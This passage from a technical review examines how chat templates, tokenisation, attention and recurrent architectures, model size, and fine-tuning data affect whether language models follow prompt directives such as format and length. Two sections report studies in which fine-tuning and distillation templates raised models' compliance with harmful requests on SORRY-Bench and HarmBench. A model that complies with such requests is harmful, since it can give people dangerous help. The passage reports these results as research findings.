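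The template's wording mattered more than the chat markers. The model trained on Alpaca's wording with markers lost half a point when the markers were removed, but fell from 33.1% to 15.6% when the markers stayed and the wording changed. Fine-tuning seems to tie behaviour to whatever text surrounds every example, including ordinary words. Some of the loss may come from correct answers in an unexpected form, since the scoring required an exact match.

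Lyu and colleagues found the same dependence in refusals. The fifth template puts a safety prompt before the problem. After fine-tuning on maths data alone, the model trained and tested with this template complied with 18.1% of a set of harmful requests, up from zero before fine-tuning. When they trained without the safety prompt and added it only for the test, the model complied with 1.1% of the requests, and its maths score was 30.0% instead of 33.5%. The increased compliance apparently depended on the training template, so using a somewhat different template at test time restored most of the refusals.

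### Varying the share of templated examples

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, studied the same problem in *distillation*, which trains a small "student" model to match the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". Their students already had instruction tuning. They trained them further on harmless questions and answers, with or without the chat template, and tested them with it. The share of templated examples varied as follows:

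| Templated share | Llama: utility | Llama: SORRY-Bench | Llama: HarmBench | Gemma: utility | Gemma: SORRY-Bench | Gemma: HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.8 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 23.6 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| 50% | 28.6 | 28.2 | 23.1 | 29.6 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| 80% | 28.7 | 29.9 | 24.5 | 30.2 | 44.4 | 18.5 |
| 100% | 29.0 | 30.9 | 39.8 | 30.2 | 51.4 | 19.6 |

Utility is the overlap between the model's answers and reference answers, averaged over four sets of instructions. It is a rough measure and a poor test of whether a model follows exact constraints. SORRY-Bench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests, and their figures are the percentage of requests the model complied with, so lower is better.

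Half the templated examples gave about 90% of the extra utility. Training without a template helped much less. Gemma's utility rose 1.3 points over the original student, compared with 7.8 with the full template, even though the questions and answers were identical. Most of what the student learned from the untemplated examples evidently didn't carry over to templated prompts.

Compliance with harmful requests generally rose with the share of templated training examples, but Llama's compliance on HarmBench fell from 29.8% to 23.1% at the half-and-half mix before rising to 39.8%. That drop contradicts the paper's statement that mixing never brought compliance below the level of training without a template.

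The students' internal activity gives further evidence. For each student, Budathoki and colleagues found a direction in the network's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and compared it with the same direction before distillation. A cosine similarity of 1 means the direction didn't change. Across the three model families, the similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 after training without the template and 0.53 to 0.75 after training with it. The researchers measured this on templated prompts, and training without the template barely changed how the network handled them.

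Students trained without a template still complied with untemplated SORRY-Bench requests 13 to 21 percentage points more often than the original students did. On templated requests, their compliance changed by about three points or less. Students trained with the template also became more compliant on untemplated requests, by 9 to 52 points, so the effect of training depended on the template mainly when training had left it out. The HarmBench results were again less clear-cut.

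### When leaving the template out helps

Matching the training template doesn't always produce the best score. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), researchers gave six models 200 maths questions with one worked example each. Applying each model's own chat template lowered accuracy for all six, usually substantially. *CaLLM* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 averaged 0.31 on one suite of tasks with the Alpaca layout and 0.21 with its native template. On a second suite, the scores were about equal, at 0.34 and 0.35.

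A worked example may explain the first result, because it gives the model a pattern it can continue without any chat training. A chat template may instead lead the model to reply conversationally, which a strict scorer then marks wrong. Gemma's largest losses under its native template were on tasks with structured output, such as code, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Both studies measured success on tasks, whereas a directive such as "be formal" gives the model no example to copy, so the model depends more on what it learned in fine-tuning. These results are therefore weak grounds for leaving out the template in ordinary use.

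### A user's report about gpt-oss

People who use gpt-oss through a hosted service never see its template, because the provider's software applies it. In OpenAI's guide for those providers, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, Kundel (2025) warns that wrongly formatted prompts can cause cascading problems in the output and will at least make tool calls worse.

One user's report, posted on the Hugging Face page for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, puts numbers on a suspected case. Besides "analysis" and "final", Harmony has a third channel, "commentary", which the model uses mostly for tool calls. The standard template lists it as valid in every prompt, including when the request defines no tools. The user removed it from those prompts and ran parts of BFCL v4, a benchmark of how well models call functions, in a mode that leaves the request's tool list empty:

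| Test | Standard template | Without "commentary" |
|---|---|---|
| Live, relevance | 3.1% | 41.4% |
| Live, simple | 3.1% | 36.7% |
| Simple Java | 18.0% | 60.5% |
| Simple JavaScript | 13.0% | 56.5% |
| Simple Python | 1.8% | 36.6% |
| Multi-turn, base | 0.2% | 14.6% |
| Irrelevance | 99.9% | 93.8% |

Only the irrelevance score fell, which supports the user's explanation. This test checks that a model makes no function call when none of the functions fits, so a model that produces nothing usable passes it almost every time. The model was quite possibly writing its calls in the commentary channel while the benchmark's software looked for them in the final answer.

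The user also says that the standard template breaks the model on nearly every task without tools. A function-calling benchmark can't establish that, and the post mentions no repeat runs. The fix also departs from OpenAI's official format, which recommends listing all three channels and includes them even in an example without tools. The fault may therefore lie in how the benchmark parsed the output rather than in the template.

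The official format was also unsettled at the time. In a discussion on the page for OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b, developers found several differences between the Hugging Face template, OpenAI's Harmony library and the written guide. For example, the template put any text before a tool call into the analysis channel, while the guide allowed a message to the user in the commentary channel. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the guide also gave the wrong closing marker for earlier answers. Two providers could each have followed an official source and sent the model different tokens for the same conversation.

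### The same text in different tokens

Even with an identical template, the same string can be split into tokens in many ways. For example, "cat" can be one token, "c" and "at", or three single letters. A tokeniser normally splits a string the same way every time, so the other splits rarely reach the model. They arise when developers change the vocabulary after training, or when software joins text in the middle of a word. In an example from Mistral AI, a model trained only on "https" as a single token can perform poorly when it receives "http" followed by "s".

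*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much tokenization matters by splitting prompts at random into smaller tokens than usual. On 20 English benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Splitting the prompts into single characters reduced these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

Models are less robust in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports a similar test in 27 languages. With random splitting, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its normal performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. The losses were greater in languages that the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces. Fine-tuning on varied tokenisations reduced the losses, and fine-tuning in English alone also helped in other languages.

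Splitting text in an unusual way can improve results. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B its prompts letter by letter, its score on writing words whose initials spell a given acronym rose from 49.7% to 57.4%. The task resembles the IFBench constraint that no two consecutive words may share a first letter. The network normally receives a token as a single unit, without its spelling, so some failures on constraints about letters may come from tokenisation rather than a failure to follow the instruction. Grouping digits from the right, so that 1000000 becomes "1", "000", "000", also raised accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

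These experiments mostly measure task accuracy, and they use far stranger splits than a tokeniser would produce for a decorator. If a model can still answer most questions from randomly split text, the way its tokeniser splits "+++Reasoning" is unlikely to be the main reason it ignores the directive.

This robustness depends on the template. Base models given text split into single letters produced misspelled nonsense, though their output often seemed to be on topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models process the odd tokens as spelling mistakes, which a base model imitates and a chat model answers fluently. To find the cause, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways and measured the share of common English words in its output. With a chat template in training, that share was 0.786. A plain layout with the words "Question" and "Answer" also preserved the robustness. With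 nothing separating each instruction from its response, the share fell to 0.070.

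## How model architecture carries an instruction to the words it governs

After tokenisation, the line "+++OutputFormat(format=json)" occupies a few positions near the start of the model's input. The closing brace of the JSON output may come thousands of tokens later, so the network has to carry information across that distance. Most language models do this with *attention*, which keeps a record of every earlier token and reads from it at each step. Some newer models combine attention with *recurrent* layers, which compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory.

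### Attention

The network represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. An attention layer contains several *heads*. Each head turns every token's vector into three shorter ones: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For the current token, the head then does three things:

1. It scores every token so far by comparing that token's key with the current query: sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d, where d is the length of the key.
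2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
3. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights: output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ.

When the model is about to start its answer to the Rome prompt, a head might give the token "json" a high weight, and the value it retrieves could make an opening brace more likely. A token in the middle of the text can also pick up the directive's content in one layer and pass it on in the next. The directive's keys and values stay in memory unchanged, so a head that gave them little weight at one step can still give them a lot at the next.

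Since the weights add up to 1, every other token competes with the directive. Suppose a directive is 20 tokens long, each of its tokens gets the score s, and all other tokens in a context of N tokens get zero. The directive's share of the head's attention is then

20eˢ / (20eˢ + N − 20).

For the directive's share to be one half, s must equal ln((N − 20)/20), which is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in a 200-token context and ln 999 ≈ 6.9 in a 20,000-token one. If s stayed at 2.2 in the longer context, the directive's share would fall to 0.9%.

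Dilution makes a distant directive harder to use, but a well-trained model can compensate. Training can push the scores of irrelevant tokens far below zero, and only some of the model's many heads need to find the directive. The required score also grows slowly, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length.

### Recurrent layers

Storing every key and value takes a lot of memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that one full attention layer needs 512 MiB for a text of about 32,000 tokens. The recurrent layer in their model needs about 1 MiB at any length.

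That layer is a version of Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models also use. Each of its heads keeps a matrix S, called the *state*, and updates it once per token. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, writes the standard update as

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

and the output as Sₜqₜ. First, the head multiplies the old state by α, a number between 0 and 1, so everything in it fades slightly. It then checks what the faded state returns for the new key. Finally, it compares this with the new value and writes a fraction β of the difference into the state. In Olmo Hybrid the erasing part is twice as strong, so a stored value can change sign as well as fade, which in theory helps the layer track things that swap places.

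An instruction can disappear from the state because it fades or because later tokens with similar keys overwrite it. If the layer always kept 99% of its state at each token (α = 0.99), 13% of the instruction's contribution would remain after 200 tokens and practically nothing after 20,000. Keeping half of it for 20,000 tokens would take an average α of about 0.99997. The network computes α separately for each token, so it can learn to keep α close to 1 when there is nothing to forget. But the layer has to keep or drop each item before it processes the later text that determines whether the item matters, and it can't recover what it has dropped.

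### Recall without attention

NVIDIA's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) was the first large controlled test of this weakness. It compared models with about 8 billion parameters, trained on the same data. One was a *transformer*, the standard design built on attention, and others used only Mamba or Mamba-2, two kinds of recurrent layer. The researchers gave each model a phone book and asked for one person's number. The transformer was almost always right for phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, its training length. The Mamba models began to fail at about 500 tokens, although their wrong answers often had many of the right digits in the right places.

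In another version, the person's name came before the phone book, like an instruction placed before the text it applies to. This helped the Mamba models, but their accuracy still declined well before 4,096 tokens.

The same models also had trouble with answer formats. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the transformer scored 38.3% and Mamba-2 scored 28.9% when they had to pick a letter without seeing worked examples. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the options and compared the probabilities of the answer texts, the scores were 37.3% and 37.7%. The recurrent model apparently had as much knowledge as the transformer but couldn't connect it to a letter. Training on about three times as much data closed nearly all of the gap on the standard format, but the phone book problem remained. More training can therefore fix an architectural weakness in following a format, but it may help less with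 exact recall.

Newer recurrent layers have the same problem with recall. Allen-Zhu, whose results have been public since December 2025 and whose full paper followed in November 2026, trained 64 models from scratch with up to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt gives the birth years of five people, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and asks for the first person's year. Guessing among the five years would be right 20% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

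| Background tokens | Recurrent models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | 94.9% to 98.2% | at least 99.5% |
| 2,000 | at most 68.2% | above 97% |
| 4,000 | at most 50.2% | 94.6% for the better one |

The recurrent state could easily hold five names and years, so Allen-Zhu thinks the models are probably limited by what they learn to keep, not by how much they can store. More training or better data might fix this. The recurrent models did at least as well as the plain transformer on most standard benchmark averages, so those averages would not have revealed this weakness.

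Attention alone doesn't guarantee recall either. With 4,000 background tokens, a plain transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.8%. A version with a modified position encoding and small extra layers that mix neighbouring tokens scored 93.1%.

It's unclear how far this applies to directives. Recurrent models do much better when the target stands out from its surroundings. In a common test that hides one odd sentence about a "magic number" in ordinary text, two of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter recurrent models scored 100% on the simplest version at 8,000 tokens. A line such as "+++OutputFormat(format=json)" stands out much like that sentence, but a request to "keep it formal" in the middle of a paragraph looks more like the birth year.

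### How hybrids fetch early information

Waleffe and colleagues also built a hybrid in which only 4 of 56 layers used attention. After further training on longer texts, it looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. Most recent large models with recurrent layers are hybrids of this kind.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) found that the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0 help look up information as well as save memory. The researchers gave the models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, one group of recurrent layers determined which word the next attention layer looked up. When the researchers copied that group's output from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another, the model answered the wrong question in 99% of cases. Removing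 the first recurrent layer while leaving every attention layer intact cut accuracy from 100% to 5%.

The arrangement seems to be general. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers in Granite models with Qwen's, without retraining either model, and accuracy recovered to between 92% and 94%. If hybrid models find instructions the same way, they need the recurrent layers to form the right query and the attention layers to retrieve the text. But looking up a word on request is simpler than applying "be formal" to every sentence, when nothing in the text prompts the model to look up the instruction.

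### Olmo 3 against Olmo Hybrid

The closest thing to a controlled test of architecture and adherence comes from Merrill and colleagues at Ai2, who published it in April 2026. Olmo 3 7B is a transformer. Olmo Hybrid 7B has the same general design, but recurrent layers replace three quarters of the attention layers. Both models went through the same three stages of post-training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, the second was supervised fine-tuning on direct answers, and the third was DPO, which trains on pairs of responses with one marked as better. These are the scores after each stage:

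| Stage | IFEval: Olmo 3 | IFEval: Hybrid | IFBench: Olmo 3 | IFBench: Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning fine-tuning | 77.9 | 80.4 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 81.7 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 82.0 | 80.5 | 29.3 | 33.3 |

The hybrid starts ahead on IFEval but ends behind, while on IFBench it is ahead at every stage, by up to four points. Merrill and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt, and IFBench has only about 300 prompts. If the scores count whole prompts and the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference in their scores is nearly four points on IFBench and over two on IFEval. All six gaps are therefore about the size chance alone would produce.

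For comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 differ by at least 18 points on IFBench. If replacing most of a model's attention layers changes the score by at most four points, architecture is unlikely to explain a gap that large, at least among models that keep some attention.

The evaluation could detect differences between the models. The hybrid led by 4.5 to 5.6 points on MMLU at every stage. After DPO, it led by 13 points on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares whole responses, but trailed by 10 to 13 points on two sets of competition maths problems. Ai2 had designed the DPO data for the transformer, and the data apparently affected the hybrid differently. Architecture and training data can therefore interact, and a recipe tuned for the hybrid might have produced different IFEval scores as well.

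The models also differ in size and training. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. The hybrid's pretraining used a better data mix and a different learning-rate schedule, and its intermediate training stage used larger batches. The instruction fine-tuning and DPO data were identical, but the first stage added examples of tool use for the hybrid, making that stage's data about 5% larger. These differences could have hidden a small effect of architecture or created the appearance of one.

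The test is also only a partial comparison of attention with recurrence. Merrill and colleagues replaced only the sliding-window attention layers, which can read just the last 4,096 tokens, and the remaining quarter of the layers use full attention in both models. IFEval prompts are usually a few sentences long, so every layer in Olmo 3 can read the directive directly unless the response is very long. The scores therefore don't measure how well either model follows a directive 20,000 tokens back.

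RULER, a set of tests that mostly ask for information from long texts, gives some idea. These are scores for the base models, before post-training:

| Model and position method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

YaRN and DroPE are two ways of preparing a model for longer texts. YaRN rescales the signal that attention layers use to locate each token, and DroPE removes it. When both models used the same method, the hybrid scored three points lower than the transformer at 4,000 tokens and six points higher at 64,000. Switching the hybrid from YaRN to DroPE added another eight points at 64,000. The choice of method, which rarely appears in a model's headline description, therefore affected long-range retrieval more than the choice between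 recurrent and sliding-window layers.

### Running the hybrid

Merrill and colleagues could reproduce good scores from the hybrid only by turning off two features of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. One is an optimisation for prompts that share a beginning. The other is compilation, which speeds up the model by merging its operations. With these features on, scores dropped steeply.

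The researchers attribute the effect of the second setting to rounding. Compilation slightly changes the results of individual calculations. An attention layer writes each key and value once and afterwards only reads them, so a rounding error in one stays there. A recurrent layer rewrites its state at every token, so after a 10,000-token answer it may have rounded the state 10,000 times. When the researchers turned compilation back on but stored the state in 32-bit numbers, most of the loss disappeared, which supports this account.

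The safe settings were slow at first. With compilation off, the hybrid generated text at roughly half the speed in the 4,000-token test, although later software changes recovered much of the difference. An operator who chose the fast default would have seen the model follow instructions badly and might well have blamed its architecture or training. The serving stack caused the failure, but only because the architecture was sensitive to it.

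### What each architecture predicts better

Overall scores can hide differences that cancel out. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared the probabilities that the same Olmo models assigned to the actual next token in identical texts. The hybrid did better on most kinds of token. On average, it gave nouns, verbs and other content words about 3.9% more probability, and function words such as "the" and "of" about 2.4% more. Its advantage nearly disappeared where the text repeated a long earlier passage word for word.

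They also built three artificial tests, with gaps of 32 to 1,024 tokens between the relevant information and the point where the model had to use it. The hybrid was better at choosing the right pronoun for a person introduced earlier and at identifying which of two things had a given property. At some distances, the transformer chose the wrong thing more often than chance. But at every distance, the transformer was better at predicting the bracket or tag that closes an open section.

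Closing brackets correctly matters for JSON, where one missing brace makes the whole output invalid. Copying matters for directives that require an exact keyword or sentence. Tracking who is who may matter more for personas and for rules about particular people. A hybrid and a transformer with equal IFEval scores would therefore probably fail on somewhat different directives, but this is a guess. Li and Merrill measured the probabilities of single tokens, and a model can give a closing brace slightly less probability and still produce it nearly every time.

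Models without any attention have a clearer disadvantage. Among three smaller models with about a billion parameters each (a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model), the recurrent one gave the continuation of repeated five-token phrases roughly 10% to 20% less probability than the other two did. Its average over all tokens looked about as good as the transformer's.

### Many instructions at once

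A prompt may contain dozens of directives that compete with each other and with the rest of the text. An attention head can give half its attention to one directive but not to each of 500, so the network has to select the ones that matter for the next few words.

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, used a benchmark called IFScale, in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 given keywords, each counting as one instruction. With 500 keywords, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews these and related results and describes three patterns of decline. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to a certain number of instructions, then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout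 dropped early.

These figures are out of date. In 2026 Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test on newer models and reported the improvement in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The 68% was therefore not a fixed limit of the technology.

Some results that look like overload may only reflect the number of instructions. If a model satisfies each instruction 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it satisfies ten at once 60% of the time and 80 at once less than 2% of the time. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested between 10 and 160 rules, and by Kutomanov's account, almost every response from each of the five models broke at least one rule when there were 80. That would happen even if adding rules made none of them harder to follow. IFScale avoids this problem by measuring the share of instructions satisfied,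 so the decline in its scores does mean that each instruction became less likely to be followed.

The type of instruction also matters. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when given a single instruction, avoided commas 100% of the time, included required keywords 98% of the time, wrote the required number of sentences 73% of the time and met counts of a specific character 62% of the time. Ten instructions about counting will therefore fail far more often than ten about keywords, whatever the architecture. Instructions can also conflict with each other, and *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that conflicts become more common as instructions accumulate and account for an important part of the decline in compliance.

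To remove these complications, Kutomanov designed a task with uniform instructions. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another, so no rule conflicts with another or is much harder. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19 rules at that accuracy. A model's "capacity" for instructions thus depends on how often it has to apply them as well as how many there are. Kutomanov tested no other model, so it is too early to compare architectures this way.

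Position in the list also has an effect, though its direction varies. In one experiment in Kutomanov's review, models had to use a list of required words. GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 were more likely to use words from early in the list, while the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 favoured late ones. Since the two Llama 2 models belong to the same family, a difference in basic architecture is an unlikely cause. Moving an important directive to the end of a prompt may therefore help with one model and hurt with another.

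In practice, prompts with more constraints also tend to be longer. The prompts in *AGENTIF* (2025), which come from real software agents, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Adherence generally falls as either length or the number of constraints increases, and results like these can't separate the two effects.

### Drift over long conversations

An instruction given at the start of a conversation gets further from the response being written with every message. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most of them open-weight, in simulated conversations with 50 user messages. A judge model checked every response against the constraints in force. The constraints came from real conversations and included "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns".

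Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first response and the last when one constraint applied from the first message, and by 38% when three did. It fell by 63% when the constraints arrived one at a time, partly because there were more constraints at the end than at the beginning. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with one constraint, 25% with three and 40% when they arrived one at a time.

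The open-weight models in this test use attention, so the directive was still in memory unless the conversation exceeded the context limit and the software dropped the oldest messages. Dilution is an obvious possible explanation, and two further results bear on it.

In some conversations, a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten messages. Each time, average accuracy returned to its initial level, even after 40 messages. Evidently, a model can still follow a recent instruction late in a long conversation, and its accuracy depends on how far back the instruction is or on what has happened since. This is consistent with dilution.

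The second result is harder to explain by distance alone. In one set of conversations, the second constraint arrived with message 6 and the third with message 11. From message 11 on, accuracy was lower than in conversations that had all three constraints from the start, even though two of the constraints were more recent. If distance were the only problem, accuracy should have been higher. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty retaining earlier constraints or combining them with new ones. The model's own earlier responses may also play a part, since the ten answers written before the third constraint arrived serve as examples of not following it.

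Repeating the instructions tests the effect of distance more directly, because the task stays the same. Kutomanov's review describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which rules about the form of the answer accumulate over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Across three models, the average share of rules satisfied fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised adherence by an average of 22.3 points. Much of the failure therefore came from difficulty finding the rules in the conversation, since the models could follow many of them once they were nearby. These models are old, but repeating the rules is easy to try on newer ones.

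The model's own output also adds distance between an instruction and the words it governs. In another test from the same review, a prompt gave requirements for particular places in a 16,000-token answer, and Qwen2-72B satisfied 24% of them.

### Model size and quantisation

A larger model can have the same kinds of layers as a smaller one, only wider or more numerous, so the effects of size should be considered separately from those of architecture. People often attribute differences between models to architecture when the models also differ in size.

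Zeng and colleagues found one way size can help. They compared two models that use the same kinds of layers in the same proportions. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, removing the recurrent layers that form the query disrupted the attention layer right after them, but later attention layers made up for it and accuracy stayed at 100%. In the 0.8-billion-parameter model, removing the corresponding layers cut accuracy to 13%.

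Allen-Zhu's recall test shows a less regular benefit from size. With 2,000 background tokens, one recurrent design scored 47.9% at 1.3 billion parameters, 54.9% at 3 billion and 68.2% at 8 billion. Another rose from 48.3% to 71.4%, then fell to 66.6%. The smaller recurrent models had trained on longer texts than the largest, which may have narrowed the gap between sizes. Even the weaker transformer of the same size did better in every case, so attention improved this kind of recall more than a sixfold increase in parameters did.

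For some lookups, neither factor is enough. Allen-Zhu also tested questions that need two steps, such as finding Bob's birth year when the text gives Ann's and says that Bob was born in the same year. When the models didn't write out the intermediate step, nearly all of them scored close to chance. The only partial exceptions were the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which scored about 50% against a chance level of 33%. An instruction like "use the same format as in your first answer" is similar, since the model must identify that format before it can use it.

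In Xu and colleagues' tests of the Qwen3.5 family, model size had a moderate effect on how well models followed the IFBench constraints themselves, roughly half the effect of switching on reasoning.

*Quantisation* means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. It changes the calculations but not the architecture or the number of parameters. Two providers can offer the same open model at different precisions, so a user who compares them is comparing precision as well as prompt software.

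Quantising the weights alters them slightly once, and the model then uses the same weights for every token. The related problem in Olmo Hybrid comes from rounding the recurrent state, which introduces a new error at each token, and these errors can build up. A hybrid could therefore tolerate 8-bit weights but fail with a low-precision state, or the reverse. Merrill and colleagues varied only how the software ran the model and stored the state. Canaverde and colleagues ran their largest Qwen model with 8-bit weights but had no full-precision run for comparison. To measure how precision affects adherence, someone would have to run one model at several precisions with the same prompts, template and software.

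## How example data teaches a model to follow instructions about style

An attention head can retrieve the word "formal" from a prompt, but it is the model's training, not its architecture, that links the word to longer sentences and fewer contractions. In pretraining, a model is trained on enough letters, contracts and chat logs to learn to write in many styles. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can then teach it to use the style requested in the prompt, as long as the examples pair the request with a matching response.

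### What the training loss rewards

An SFT example consists of a prompt x and a wanted response y of N tokens. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Each term is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The sum covers only the response, so predicting the prompt well does not reduce it. Using the prompt reduces the sum only where it makes the response easier to predict.

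A style directive has an effect only if the responses in the training data change with it. Suppose half of the prompts ask for a formal tone and their responses start with "Good", while the other half ask for a casual tone and start with "Hey". A model that ignores the directive can at best give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on that token. A model that uses the directive can bring the loss to zero, so training pushes the model to use it. If 99% of the prompts ask for a formal tone, ignoring the directive gives an average loss of only 0.056, about a twelfth as much. If all of them do, the model can bring the loss to zero by always writing formally, and a later request for a casual tone may have no effect.

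*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* uses a ratio to measure how much the instruction in a single example helps a model predict the response. The ratio is the response's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) with the instruction present, divided by its perplexity without it. A ratio close to 1 means the instruction barely helped. The paper applies the ratio to whole instructions, but a developer could apply it to a single directive by removing only that line from the prompt.

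### Length

The evidence is clearest for instructions about length, because a program can count words. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang et al., 2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. None wrote much more than 2,000 words, although models of this kind could read inputs of 100,000 tokens.

The researchers suspected the fine-tuning data. They took one base model, GLM-4-9B, and a set of 180,000 chat examples, and fine-tuned the model three times, each time leaving out all responses above a certain length:

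| Longest response in training | Share of examples kept | Longest output on request |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

Raising the cap on example answers from 1,000 to 2,000 words restored only 1.9% of the examples, roughly 3,400, but doubled the model's longest output. The architecture, the pretraining and nearly all of the fine-tuning data stayed the same. GLM-4-9B's pretraining had also included much longer documents, but not as answers to requests.

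Bai and colleagues then made 6,000 examples with responses of 2,000 to 32,000 words. GPT-4o planned each text and wrote it one paragraph at a time. They trained the model on these and the 180,000 general examples, then scored how close it came to the requested length. An exact match scores 100, and a text less than a third of the requested length scores zero. For comparison, they tried 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, with matching instructions that a model wrote afterwards.

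| Training data | Under 500 words requested | 500–2,000 | 2,000–4,000 | Over 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 83.8 | 77.8 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Plus 6,000 long responses to user requests | 83.9 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| Plus 6,000 existing texts with invented instructions | 80.1 | 77.9 | 18.1 | 0 |

Training on long responses to user requests fixed the model's long texts and hardly affected its short ones, so the model had learned to match its length to the request rather than to write more every time. Training on existing texts paired with invented instructions taught it nothing about length, though these texts were just as long. Bai and colleagues blame messy web text and instructions that didn't resemble real users' requests. Another possible reason is that the invented instructions seldom stated a word count, in which case the model couldn't learn from them to connect a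 stated word count with the length of the text.

The way a developer averages the loss matters too. If the software first averages the loss within each response, a token in a 10,000-token response counts a hundredth as much as a token in a 100-token response. Bai and colleagues found that this made long outputs worse, so they averaged over all tokens in the batch instead. Two developers with identical data could therefore produce models that follow length directives differently.

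The 2,000-word ceiling has since risen, though slowly at first. In March 2025, *WritingBench* (2025) reported that most models still stopped at about 3,000 tokens. Models can also learn to write at length without example responses. That June, *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) described a model trained this way, which started as a base model and learned to write very long texts through reinforcement learning.

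Learning to write long reasoning traces doesn't seem to help models write long answers. In public datasets, *SnowballCost* (2026) found that the 99th percentile of response length was between 16,000 and 22,000 tokens for four sets of reasoning examples, but below 4,000 for ordinary chat. Yet *LongWeave* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, averaged 874 tokens when asked for 1,000 and only 1,585 when asked for 8,000. Alibaba's Qwen3 models kept closer to the requested length than its earlier Qwen2.5 models.

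Length also varies from run to run. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, gave models the same request five times. Asked for a 100-section story of about 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 176 and stopped after two sections every time. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do much better. A version of Llama trained on the LongWriter data wrote more, but the training did not make its length reliable. For some target lengths, the standard deviation of its output length slightly exceeded the average.

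To hit an exact length, a model also has to keep track of how much it has written. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) rewarded four small models for coming close to a target length and also had them practise counting the words in their own outputs. Scores on three length tests rose by about 21 points on average, 4.6 points more than with the best reward-only method. Models may therefore fail to follow an instruction like "in 200 words" partly because they can't tell how many words they have written.

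### Format

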